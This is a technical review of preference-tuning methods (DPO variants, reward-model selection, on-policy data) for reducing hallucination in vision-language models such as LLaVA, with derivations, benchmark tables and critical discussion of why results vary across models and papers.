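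Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because training seeks them out. Suppose one answer in 64 contains a phrase that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. The phrase appears in about 3% of random pairs, so it barely affects measured accuracy. But if a developer samples 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^{64} \approx 0.63$$

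and the developer would keep a wrongly scored answer about 63% of the time.

In a test of this kind by Li's team, InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, a reward model chose one, and GPT-4o rated it.

| How the answer was chosen | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench, judged with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| Reward model trained on VLFeedback | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
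| Reward model trained on POVID | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| Reward model trained on RLHF-V | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |

In three of the nine cases, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers gave a worse result than no selection, though one of those differences was tiny. With the reweighted reward models, all nine results were better than no selection. This is good evidence that relying on text does harm, but only for selection among finished answers, not for training.

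There is less evidence on training itself. When Zhang's team trained LLaVA-OV-7B on its own ranked answers, more accurate reward models improved it only marginally. On some hard multiple-choice questions, all eight of the model's answers were wrong, so there was no correct answer for a reward model to select.

Zou's team found that judging answers more accurately didn't reliably lead to writing better ones. Their method, PrefMind, trains one model to write answers and another to criticize them. At 4 billion parameters, PPO and GRPO achieved higher preference accuracy than PrefMind, but PrefMind raised the average benchmark score by 2.4 points, while PPO raised it by 1.1 and GRPO lowered it by 0.4. The methods differed in more than accuracy, and because the paper lists only one random seed, a gap of about a point could be chance.

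## Why models learn poorly from responses they did not write

Even accurate labels help little if the model can't learn from the answers it is shown. RLAIF-V, for instance, worked better when both answers came from LLaVA-1.5-7B itself than when the preferred answer was a human correction. One explanation is that a model learns little from an answer it would have been very unlikely to write.

On-policy data are answers that the model being trained would be likely to produce, and off-policy data are answers it would almost never produce. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that chooses the outputs.) *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer $y$ as on-policy if $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x) > \epsilon$, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives answer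 $y$ to image $I$ and prompt $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive threshold.

In offline tuning, developers collect all the pairs before training, with answers written by the model or an expert, while in online tuning the model writes new answers as it trains. Offline pairs can start out on-policy and become outdated as the model changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes settings in between, where a copy of the model writes the answers and developers update that copy every $s$ training steps. At $s = 1$, training is fully online.

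### The KL argument and the DPO gradient

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which keeps the tuned model close to the reference model, is a sum over all possible answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)\, \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x)}$$

Suppose the tuned model gives an answer a probability of 10%. As the reference model's probability for that answer approaches zero, the ratio of the two probabilities grows without limit, and so does the penalty. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can never learn a preferred answer whose probability under the reference model is close to zero.

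DPO's loss has no separate penalty term, so they also examine its gradient, which determines how each training step changes the parameters. With $s(y)$ as in the DPO loss, the log of the ratio between the tuned and reference probabilities, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,x)\big)\Big], \qquad w = \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_l) - s(y_w)]\big)$$

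The part in round brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight $w$, which sets how strongly the pair affects training, starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make a language model degenerate. But the weight depends on how much the probabilities have changed since training began, and a large relative change can still leave the preferred answer very unlikely.

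Suppose an expert writes a 60-token answer with a log-probability of −150 under the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training raises the log-probability by 40, to −110, while the rejected answer stays where it was. The weight is then

$$w = \sigma(-0.1 \times 40) = \sigma(-4) \approx 0.02$$

The pair now has about 4% of its original influence on training, but the probability of the whole answer is still only about $10^{-48}$, so the model will almost never write it.

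An on-policy answer of the same length might start with a log-probability of −30. This can't rise by 40, because the maximum is zero, so the answer's weight can't fall this far unless the rejected answer also becomes less likely.

### Three ways to build a preference pair

Yang and colleagues sort DPO methods for reducing hallucination into three groups:

| Type of pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Weakness |
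|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors (POVID) | A reference answer, often from the model's instruction-tuning data | The same answer with added errors | The model may never make the added errors, and its own errors remain |
| Expert corrections (RLHF-V, HA-DPO, HSA-DPO) | An expert's revision | The original answer from a model | The revision is often off-policy |
| Ranked own answers (RLAIF-V) | The model's better answer | The model's worse answer | Both answers may contain the same error, so training needs many pairs and several rounds |

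They report that ranking the model's own answers worked best. In their tests on AMBER, 34.7% of the original LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers contained a hallucination. The rate was 16.2% after RLAIF-V, 34.3% after POVID and 35.6% after HA-DPO. But these methods also used different prompts, labelers and amounts of data.

HSA-DPO is an exception. Its paper reports that the corrections cut the 13-billion-parameter model's rate from 31.8% to 13.4%. One likely reason is that LLaVA-1.5-13B rewrote the faulty sentences itself, so the corrections may have been closer to on-policy than GPT-4's would have been.

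### Supervised training before DPO

Yang's team wanted to keep expert corrections but make them easier to learn from. Their method, On-Policy Alignment DPO or OPA-DPO, has four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 prompts from RLAIF-V's dataset.
2. GPT-4V checks each answer against the image and a reference answer. It scores every sentence from 1 to 4 and rewrites the faulty ones with as few changes as possible.
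3. The model learns to imitate the corrections and the reference answers through supervised training. This makes them more likely, and the resulting model becomes the new reference model.
4. DPO starts from that model and treats both the corrections and the reference answers as better than the original answers.

The DPO loss also has two extra terms. One trains the model to give a good answer a higher probability with the intact image than with 30% of its pixels masked. The other discourages any drop in the probability of the preferred answer. Such drops are common in DPO because the standard loss depends only on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' log-probabilities, so it can improve while both answers become less likely.

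The supervised step has a precedent in the original DPO paper, where Rafailov and colleagues recommended training on the preferred answers when the model that produced a preference dataset isn't available to serve as the reference model.

To test the step, Yang's team took 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily and measured their average log-probability per token. It barely changed after DPO without the supervised step, but rose considerably after OPA-DPO. They also measured the average KL divergence per token between different versions of the model:

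| Versions compared | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone and the original | 0.039 | 0.044 |
| Supervised step alone and the original | 0.276 | 0.174 |
| OPA-DPO and the original | 0.371 | 0.261 |
| OPA-DPO and its new reference model | 0.025 | 0.036 |

The first three rows show that DPO alone hardly moved the model, but that doesn't mean off-policy answers blocked learning. In the last row, DPO moved the model even less after the supervised step had made the corrections more likely, so small movements seem normal for DPO with these settings. The supervised step also started with a learning rate 20 times as high, which helps explain why it changed the model more.

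The benchmark results are stronger evidence:

| Model and training | AMBER: answers with a hallucination | AMBER: objects covered | Object HalBench: answers with a false object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 34.7% | 51.6% | 55.7% |
| 7B, DPO without the supervised step | 22.6% | 48.0% | 23.0% |
| 7B, supervised step alone | 23.2% | 52.8% | 28.0% |
| 7B, OPA-DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 13.0% |
| 13B, original | 31.8% | 51.9% | 51.0% |
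| 13B, DPO without the supervised step | 27.5% | 50.4% | 32.7% |
| 13B, supervised step alone | 21.4% | 54.1% | 31.3% |
| 13B, OPA-DPO | 12.8% | 48.3% | 16.3% |

Adding the supervised step roughly halved the hallucination rate compared with DPO alone, though some of that gain may come from two more passes through the data. The supervised step alone also reduced hallucination, and it slightly increased the share of objects the model mentioned. The full method lowered that share. In one example, the tuned model described a woman talking on her phone but no longer mentioned the room she was in.

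On POPE's hardest yes-or-no questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because it answered "yes" less often. Its general score on LLaVA-Bench hardly changed.

The paper's abstract reports that OPA-DPO reduced hallucination by a further 13.26% and 5.39% compared with RLAIF-V. These figures are percentages of the original model's hallucination rate. The differences are 4.6 percentage points on AMBER and 3 on Object HalBench, where 3 points is 9 of 300 answers. OPA-DPO needed far fewer examples (4,800 against 16,000), but RLAIF-V's model covered more objects and did better on MMHal-Bench.

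### How far the argument holds

In practice, no vision-language model gives an answer zero probability, because the softmax function that turns its scores into probabilities gives every token some chance. The KL penalty is therefore finite, and "never learned" applies only in the limiting case where an answer's probability is zero.

Under the solution to the preference-tuning objective, two answers are equally likely only if the reward for the one less likely under the reference model is higher by $\beta$ times the difference between their log-probabilities under that model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expert answer at −150 would need a reward $0.1 \times 120 = 12$ higher than the model's own answer at −30. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 12 means that a labeler would choose the model's own answer only about six times in a million, and few real preferences are that clear.

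A light correction is much easier to learn. If changing a few words lowers the log-probability from −30 to −50, the reward gap needs to be only 2, which corresponds to a labeler preferring the correction 88% of the time. This may explain why RLHF-V's corrections, which left most of each answer unchanged, reduced hallucination. The model also doesn't need to reproduce a whole answer to benefit from it. Learning that the clock shows ten past three is enough, and that may depend on only a few tokens.

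Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, give another reason to doubt the strict version of the claim. They show that the model with the lowest possible DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions that the preferred and rejected answers come from. Suppose an expert often writes a certain answer but the reference model, which supplies the rejected answers, almost never does. The fraction is then very large, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the formula raises it to the tenth power, which more than makes up for the small $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. So the DPO loss does favour learning the expert's answer. The result assumes perfect training and independently drawn answers, and in practice training slows down long before that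 point, as the example of the shrinking weight shows.

Models therefore seem to learn from off-policy answers, but slowly. DPO without the supervised step still cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER by a third, although the loss term that masks the image may have contributed.

OPA-DPO also depends heavily on outside resources. It needs GPT-4V to find and correct the errors, but according to the paper, GPT-4V's feedback can contain hallucinations. The reference answers are the preferred answers from RLAIF-V's dataset, so they also depend on that method's AI labeler.

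### Replacing expert answers with the model's own

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (December 2025), Yu, Xu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by building each pair entirely from the model's own answers. They also argue that off-policy training leaves a model's most likely hallucinations in place.

Suppose a photograph shows two cats, and the model gives "three" a probability of 50% and "two" 30%. An expert writes "a pair of cats". Training on that answer makes "a" more likely, but according to the paper, "three" remains more likely than "two".

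The proof only weakly supports this claim. According to the proof, the lead of "three" over "two" can't shrink, but its own equations imply that the lead can't grow. Training on "a" lowers the scores of other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the score of "three" falls more than that of "two", although it stays higher if the steps are small. The proof also doesn't depend on who wrote the answer, doesn't cover an expert's answer that uses the word "two", and leaves out the rejected answer, which DPO would use to lower the score of "three".

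The experiments are more convincing. The team first trained a classifier, based on Qwen2-VL-7B, to judge whether an answer contains any hallucination. Its training data consisted of 8,400 answers labelled by DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model that compared them with reference answers and never received the images. Training LLaVA-1.5 then took two rounds:

1. In the off-policy round, a reference answer is preferred over one of the model's own hallucinated answers.
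2. In the on-policy round, the updated model writes five answers to each prompt. The classifier, which also receives the reference answer, estimates the probability that each one contains a hallucination.
3. The answer with the lowest probability becomes the preferred one if that probability is below 0.5. The answer with the highest becomes the rejected one if its probability is above 0.5. The team drops prompts where all five answers fall on the same side.

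Dropping those prompts addresses RLAIF-V's weakness because, if the classifier is right, a preferred answer should contain no hallucination. DPO also gives the most weight to pairs the model can't yet distinguish, up to twice as much as to pairs it already distinguishes easily.

To isolate the effect of on-policy answers, the team repeated the second round with reference answers in place of the model's own preferred answers. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The second and third rows use ordinary DPO without the extra weighting.

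| Training | Object HalBench: answers with a false object | MMHal-Bench: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | 48.7% | 50% |
| Second round, reference answers preferred | 24.3% | 48% |
| Second round, model's own answers preferred | 13.7% | 34% |
| Full method | 12.3% | 30% |

This is the best-controlled comparison in the multimodal work, because the main change was the source of the preferred answers. That change made a difference of 32 answers out of 300 on Object HalBench. Reference answers still halved the rate of false objects. They may also have differed from the model's answers in style or length, which could account for part of the 32-answer difference.

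The team also tried keeping the prompts it would normally filter out, which almost doubled the data but raised the rate of false objects from 13.7% to 19.0%.

This method therefore depends less on expert-written answers, but it still needs reference answers for every prompt, labels from DeepSeek-V3 and a classifier built on another company's model.

### Offline and online tuning compared

In *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues at Apple (2024) compared offline and online tuning on LLaVA 1.6-7B, a stronger successor to LLaVA-1.5. For offline tuning, they trained on existing preference pairs. For online tuning, they kept the prompts and images but had the model write new answers during training, which the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA 1.6 labeled. For mixed tuning, they chose between the two kinds of pair at random.

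| Data and method | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judged with images | LLaVA-Bench | Share of objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.4 | 2.71 | 79.0 | 68.1% |
| POVID, offline | 88.1 | 3.07 | 78.6 | 73.5% |
| POVID, online | 86.5 | 2.94 | 82.6 | 68.5% |
| POVID, mixed | 88.0 | 3.10 | 82.8 | 74.5% |
| RLHF-V, offline | 83.9 | 3.26 | 70.6 | 64.3% |
| RLHF-V, online | 85.4 | 3.27 | 79.7 | 68.1% |
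| RLHF-V, mixed | 85.6 | 3.16 | 78.5 | 67.8% |

With RLHF-V's data, online tuning was better than offline tuning on almost every measure. This fits the on-policy argument, since the offline pairs consist of other models' answers and human corrections. The clearest difference was on LLaVA-Bench, where offline tuning lowered the model's score by about 8 points.

With POVID's data, offline tuning did better on both hallucination tests, even though its rejected answers contain artificial errors. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that POVID's pairs target hallucination directly, whereas two answers sampled from the model may not differ much in hallucination. POVID's preferred answers also come from LLaVA's instruction data, so the model may already have assigned them fairly high probability. Some of the smaller differences may be noise, since the original model's LLaVA-Bench score is 79.0 in this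 comparison but 80.9 elsewhere in the paper.

The gains from online tuning also depended on the outside labeler. When the 7-billion-parameter model labeled its own answers to POVID's prompts, its MMHal-Bench score after training was 2.72, almost the same as before. With the larger labeler, the score was 2.94.

In another experiment, the team varied which model wrote the preferred answers, while GPT-4 created the rejected ones by adding errors to them. Training on answers from LLaVA-1.5 worked about as well as training on answers from GPT-4V, with scores of 3.01 and 3.02 on MMHal-Bench and 88.6 and 86.8 on LLaVA-Bench. LLaVA-1.5 is much weaker than GPT-4V, but it is from the same family as the model being trained. Its answers may have been as useful because they were closer to what that model would write.

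### When outside answers help more

A model can't learn much from its own answers if they are all poor, as MM-RLHF's developers found with LLaVA-OV-7B.

Experiments on text-only models suggest that the best source of training answers depends on how well trained the model already is. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained several models on either the models' own answers or answers from an existing dataset, with the same labeler for both. The table shows the percentage-point change in each model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after one round.

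| Model at the start of the round | Trained on its own answers | Trained on existing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on existing answers | +12.5 | +3.0 |
| Phi-2 | −1.6 | +0.2 |

Llama-3, which had already been tuned extensively, gained about three times as much from its own answers as from existing ones. Zephyr gained more from existing answers at first, then more from its own. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later needs high-quality answers close to what it would write. OPA-DPO and the December 2025 method follow roughly this order, using outside answers first and then DPO on answers the model is likely to write.

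Pan and colleagues found that better preferred answers consistently improved DPO's results on text, while the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. They also warn that relying too heavily on a model's own answers can make training unstable. However, in the mathematics experiments in *3D-Properties* (2024), the common practice of pairing a correct solution from the dataset with the model's own wrong answer did harm. Training was most stable and effective when the model had written both answers.

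All the multimodal comparisons of on-policy and off-policy answers described here used LLaVA models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect on newer models is uncertain. The problem mainly affects tuning on fixed datasets. The kind of reinforcement learning used for Qwen3-VL largely avoids it because the model learns from answers it recently wrote.

On-policy data takes more work for developers who use fixed datasets, because they can't simply reuse it for another model. *S2H-DPO* (2026) criticizes MIA-DPO, which builds pairs from a model's own hallucinations, for needing a new dataset for each model. RLAIF-V has the same drawback, since a developer who switched models would have to repeat most of the data collection.

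## Why results differ across models, datasets and benchmarks

Testing the SIMA paper's claim that outside resources make alignment results unstable requires a definition of "unstable". Suppose a developer tunes a model on a preference dataset and the model then hallucinates less. The result is unstable if the same data and method don't help a second model, if they damage other skills, or if another training run with a different random seed gives a clearly different score. A change in the test, such as a higher limit on answer length, can also change the score without any change to the model.

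### Losses on other skills

Preference tuning often reduces hallucination but also weakens some other ability. Yang and colleagues, who developed a method in which the model judges its own answers, compared several earlier methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of these, CSR, ranks the model's own answers with help from CLIP. The VisWiz benchmark consists of questions that visually impaired people asked about photographs they had taken.

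| Tuning of LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR_S (lower is better) | POPE | MME | VisWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 85.9 | 1,858.9 | 50.0 |
| Silkie's data | 40.3% | 83.7 | 1,754.5 | 52.6 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 38.7% | 81.5 | 1,825.6 | 51.7 |
| POVID | 35.2% | 86.9 | 1,778.1 | 53.6 |
| RLHF-V | 29.7% | 86.2 | 1,838.6 | 54.2 |
| CSR | 30.6% | 86.9 | 1,851.5 | 53.1 |

All five methods reduced false objects in descriptions and raised the VisWiz score but lowered the MME score. Silkie's data lowered MME the most, by 5.6%. LLaVA-RLHF lost 4.4 points on POPE, a hallucination test. A model can therefore describe pictures more accurately and still get worse at yes-or-no questions about what is in them.

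Yang and colleagues ran or compiled these tests to support their own competing method. That method raised the total MME score to 1,879.8, but only because the reasoning score rose by more than the perception score fell (from 1,510.7 to 1,500.6).

Another team also found losses. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO on three datasets. One of these, BPO, is much larger than the other two, and its rejected answers come from weakening the image or having a language model add errors.

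| Data used for DPO | Object HalBench: answers with a false object | MME, perception part | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 1,510.7 | 62.0 |
| 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback (GPT-4V's ratings) | 49.0% | 1,368.5 | 59.8 |
| 10,000 pairs from LLaVA-RLHF (human labels) | 58.3% | 1,415.9 | 60.7 |
| 180,000 pairs from BPO | 43.3% | 1,409.4 | 45.3 |

The perception score fell with all three datasets, so the loss isn't specific to labels from AI models. BPO reduced false objects the most, but it also lowered the score on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, by far the most. LLaVA-RLHF's labels made false objects more common in this comparison, though the LLaVA-RLHF model in Yang's table had fewer than the original model. LLaVA-RLHF's developers used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, which might explain the difference.

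### Gains that depend on the starting model

VLFeedback's ratings raised Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score on MME by about 100 points but lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's by 142. The two experiments used different amounts of data, but the effect of BPO's pairs also varied widely between models. On AMBER, DPO with these pairs lowered the share of answers containing a hallucination from 70.4% to 59.0% for LLaVA-OV-7B, barely changed it for LLaVA-1.5-7B (36.4% to 35.7%), and raised it from 33.9% to 45.7% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. LLaVA-1.5-13B also mentioned more of the objects present (61.9%, up from 52.4%), so it was probably writing fuller descriptions with more room for mistakes.

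In *RE-ALIGN*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested earlier methods on the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, using tuned models that other teams had released. No method consistently improved both versions on POPE, which has three difficulty settings. SIMA scored slightly below the original model in all three settings at both sizes. CSR scored below the original in all three at 7 billion parameters but above it in two of the three at 13 billion. POVID, which the team tested only at 7 billion, gained in one setting and lost in two.

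However, the largest of these changes was 0.37 points. The scores in the hardest setting are consistent with a test of about 3,000 questions, which would mean the three methods differed from the original 7-billion-parameter model by only one to three answers. These results are closer to no change than to a loss. They also don't show whether improvements in written descriptions carry over to the larger model, because POPE has only yes-or-no questions. Xing's own method gained up to 0.5 points on the smaller model and 0.6 to 2.0 points on the larger one.

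SIMA and CSR, which train a model on its own answers, did no better in this test than POVID, which relies on GPT-4V. This suggests that outside resources are not the main cause of instability.

Better starting models may also have less room to improve. In Yang's tests, CSR cut CHAIR_S by 18.2 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B but by only 1.8 on VILA, a more advanced model whose rate started at only 31.0%. The gain from the team's self-judgment method shrank similarly.

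Comparing published results can't show which of these factors matters most. Amirloo and colleagues point out that each new paper tends to change the dataset, the tuning method and often the starting model at once. Experiments that keep the data fixed and change the training objective are more informative.

### Preference tuning that ignores the image

DPO shares the weakness of reward models that judge by wording alone: it can reduce its loss without using the picture.

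Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, used DPO to train two copies of Bunny-3B, a small model from 2024. Both copies were trained on the same 10,000 pairs from Silkie's data, but with every image removed for one of them. The copy trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench as the other, or slightly better.

Their remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison between two images to the DPO loss. The answer stays the same, but the model has to find it more likely with the original image $I$ than with $I'$, a randomly cropped copy that contains less information:

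$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w \mid I) - s(y_w \mid I')\,]\big)$$

Here $s(y_w \mid I)$ is the same log-ratio as in the DPO loss, with the image shown explicitly. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 5. If the model has only learned to prefer the wording, the log-probability rises by 5 with either image, so the difference is zero and this loss stays at 0.693. If the log-probability rises only with the original image, the loss falls to 0.474.

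Another term, $-\log \sigma(\beta\, s(y_w \mid I))$, penalizes making the preferred answer less likely, and OPA-DPO has a similar term. The full mDPO loss adds these two terms to the DPO loss.

| Training | Bunny-3B: answers with a false object | Bunny-3B: MMHal-Bench score | LLaVA-1.5-7B: answers with a false object | LLaVA-1.5-7B: MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 2.11 | 54.7% | 2.19 |
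| DPO | 44.3% | 2.28 | 49.0% | 2.14 |
| mDPO | 27.0% | 2.96 | 35.7% | 2.39 |

The comparison between images contributed the most. Without it, 40.3% of Bunny's answers contained a false object, compared with 34.3% without the other added term. The choice of second image also mattered. The rate was 40.7% when a random, unrelated photograph replaced the crop, probably because the model could tell the two images apart too easily.

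About half of Bunny's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from questions that contain a false claim about the picture. The average score on these questions rose from 1.50 to 4.17 out of 6. They are a good test of whether a model uses the image, but the benchmark has only 12 of them. Bunny also became less thorough. The share of objects it mentioned on AMBER fell from 75.6% to 67.4%.

Xing and colleagues used a similar loss but replaced the crop with a similar photograph from the training set. Adding this loss to DPO, with the same data, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, from 66.3 to 68.1, but changed its POPE scores by less than half a point. The benefit therefore varies, but neither team needed new preference labels for the extra comparison. Some of the damage that developers might attribute to poor labels seems to come from how DPO uses them.

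### Overfitting to easy pairs

Qiu and colleagues suggest that DPO also overemphasizes pairs the model can already tell apart. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 90% of BPO and sorted the remaining pairs into four groups by difficulty. DPO treats $\beta s(y)$ as an answer's reward, and this reward rose faster for preferred answers in the easiest group than in the hardest.

Although the team calls this overfitting, none of these pairs were in the training data, so what the model learned did carry over to new pairs, but more to easy ones. In a more direct test, which trained on a quarter of the data at a time, whether easy pairs gave worse results depended on how difficulty was measured. With CLIP as the measure, 41.3% of answers contained a false object after training on the hardest quarter and 52.7% after training on the easiest. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 46.7% and 46.3%.

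Their remedy, DA-DPO, gives each pair its own value of $\beta$:

1. CLIP scores how well each answer matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B computes each answer's log-probability.
2. For each of these two helper models, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's is the gap $g$. A large gap means an easy pair.
3. The method converts each gap to a number between 0 and 1, $\hat{g} = \Phi\big((g - \bar{g})/d\big)$, where $\bar{g}$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps in the dataset and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.
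4. It averages the two numbers and adds 1:

$$\hat{\beta} = 1 + \frac{a_C\,\hat{g}_C + a_L\,\hat{g}_L}{a_C + a_L}$$

The subscripts $C$ and $L$ stand for CLIP and LLaVA, and $a$ is the share of pairs for which the helper named by the subscript scores the preferred answer higher. The DPO loss then uses $\hat{\beta}\beta$ in place of $\beta$.

A pair's influence on a training step is $\hat{\beta}\beta\,\sigma(-\hat{\beta}\beta\,\Delta)$, where $\Delta = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ measures how far the model separates the two answers. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, an easy pair has a $\hat{\beta}$ of 1.9 and a hard one has 1.1. At the start, when $\Delta$ is zero, the easy pair has more influence (0.19 against 0.11). When $\Delta$ reaches 10 for both, the easy pair's influence has dropped to 0.008, but the hard pair's has dropped only to 0.022. The model therefore learns the easy pairs quickly, and the hard ones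 then have more influence on training.

| Model and training on BPO | Object HalBench: answers with a false object | SEED-Bench | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 54.7% | 66.1 | 62.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 43.3% | 57.8 | 45.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DA-DPO | 39.7% | 64.8 | 59.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 56.3% | 67.5 | 63.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DPO | 39.0% | 53.5 | 60.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, DA-DPO | 37.0% | 61.4 | 61.5 |
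| LLaVA-OV-7B, original | 41.3% | 75.8 | 59.6 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B, DPO | 34.3% | 73.7 | 55.0 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B, DA-DPO | 28.0% | 75.6 | 59.2 |

DA-DPO recovered much of what DPO had lost on SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, and on GQA. Deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs instead left LLaVA-1.5-7B with SEED-Bench scores of 50 to 52, lower than with ordinary DPO.

Some of DA-DPO's advantage over DPO comes from a larger $\beta$. The main comparison sets $\beta$ to 0.2 for DA-DPO and 0.1 for DPO. On AMBER, 28.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers contained a hallucination after DA-DPO and 35.7% after DPO. Raising DPO's $\beta$ to 0.2 lowered its rate to 30.0%, which removes most of the difference. The larger $\beta$ is less likely to explain the advantage on SEED-Bench, where DA-DPO scored higher than DPO at every value of $\beta$ tested.

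In the same tests, DPO was sensitive to its settings. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the GQA score from 45.3 to 58.5 but lowered the SEED-Bench score from 57.7 to 47.9. DA-DPO was sensitive to the choice of helper models, which are outside resources. Replacing CLIP with a larger model of the same kind cut the SEED-Bench score from 64.8 to 56.2, but replacing both helpers raised it slightly, to 65.5.

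A smaller test of DA-DPO used 50,000 pairs and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model from 2025. DA-DPO reduced the share of the model's answers with a false object from 30.7% to 25.0%. But the POPE score fell from 88.6 to 80.6, GQA fell from 62.5 to 56.4, and the model mentioned fewer of the objects in AMBER's pictures. A newer model from another family can therefore also lose other skills, even with a method designed to prevent such losses.

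### Different scores for the same model

Some of the variation between papers comes from the tests. The original LLaVA-1.5-7B, before any preference tuning, has very different scores on what appear to be the same measures:

| Measure | Scores listed for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|
| CHAIR_S on COCO photographs | 22.4% and 48.8% (Yang and colleagues), 50.8% (SIMA's developers) |
| CHAIR_I on Object HalBench | 15.9% and 25.2% (Wang and colleagues) |
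| AMBER: answers with a hallucination | 34.7% and 36.4% (Wang and colleagues) |
| MME, reasoning part | 307.5 (Qiu and colleagues), 348.2 (Yang and colleagues), 357.9 (Xing and colleagues) |

Yang's CHAIR_S score is 22.4% in a comparison of ways to generate text and 48.8% in the comparison of tuning methods, probably because the two used different limits on answer length. The paper's timing test uses CHAIR64, whose name suggests a limit of 64 tokens. Longer answers mention more objects, but that can't fully explain the gap, because CHAIR_I also differed (5.8% and 14.9%). Models may describe the obvious objects first and guess more as they go on.

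Chance differences between samples of images are too small to explain the gap. If a share $p$ of $n$ answers contains an error, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a rate near 50% is about 2 points with 500 images, but about 5 points with the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, so small changes on that test are weak evidence of a real difference. DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 57% to 65%, while it reduced false objects on Object HalBench. The increase is about eight answers, which could be chance.

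The size of a reported improvement can also depend on the baseline score. Wang and Qiu both report that 34.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on AMBER contained a hallucination after DPO on VLFeedback's pairs. Wang compares this with 34.7% for the original model, an improvement of 0.2 percentage points, while Qiu compares it with 36.4%, an improvement of 1.9 points.

Two teams can reach opposite conclusions even with the same baseline. Yang and Xing both report a VisWiz score of about 50.0 for the original model. In Yang's table, POVID raises the score to 53.6 and CSR raises it to 53.1. In Xing's table, POVID scores 49.8 and CSR scores 47.0. Differences in prompt wording or in how the scoring program reads answers might explain this, since VisWiz answers are short and easy to mark wrong for their format.

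Results also vary because GPT models score some benchmarks. After DPO training on BPO's preference pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on LLaVA-Bench, which is scored by GPT-4, rose from 63.8 to 70.5, while its GQA score fell by almost 17 points. Longer, more conversational answers could explain both changes if GPT-4 gives higher scores to detailed answers and GQA's scoring is designed for answers of a word or two. Xing and colleagues left GPT-4-scored benchmarks out of one experiment, partly for reproducibility.

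### Repeated training runs

In the narrowest sense, a training procedure is unstable if repeating it gives different results. The random seed controls chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Qiu and colleagues trained with three seeds, and the reward curves on held-out pairs barely differed. But they repeated only this analysis, and similar rewards don't guarantee similar benchmark scores.

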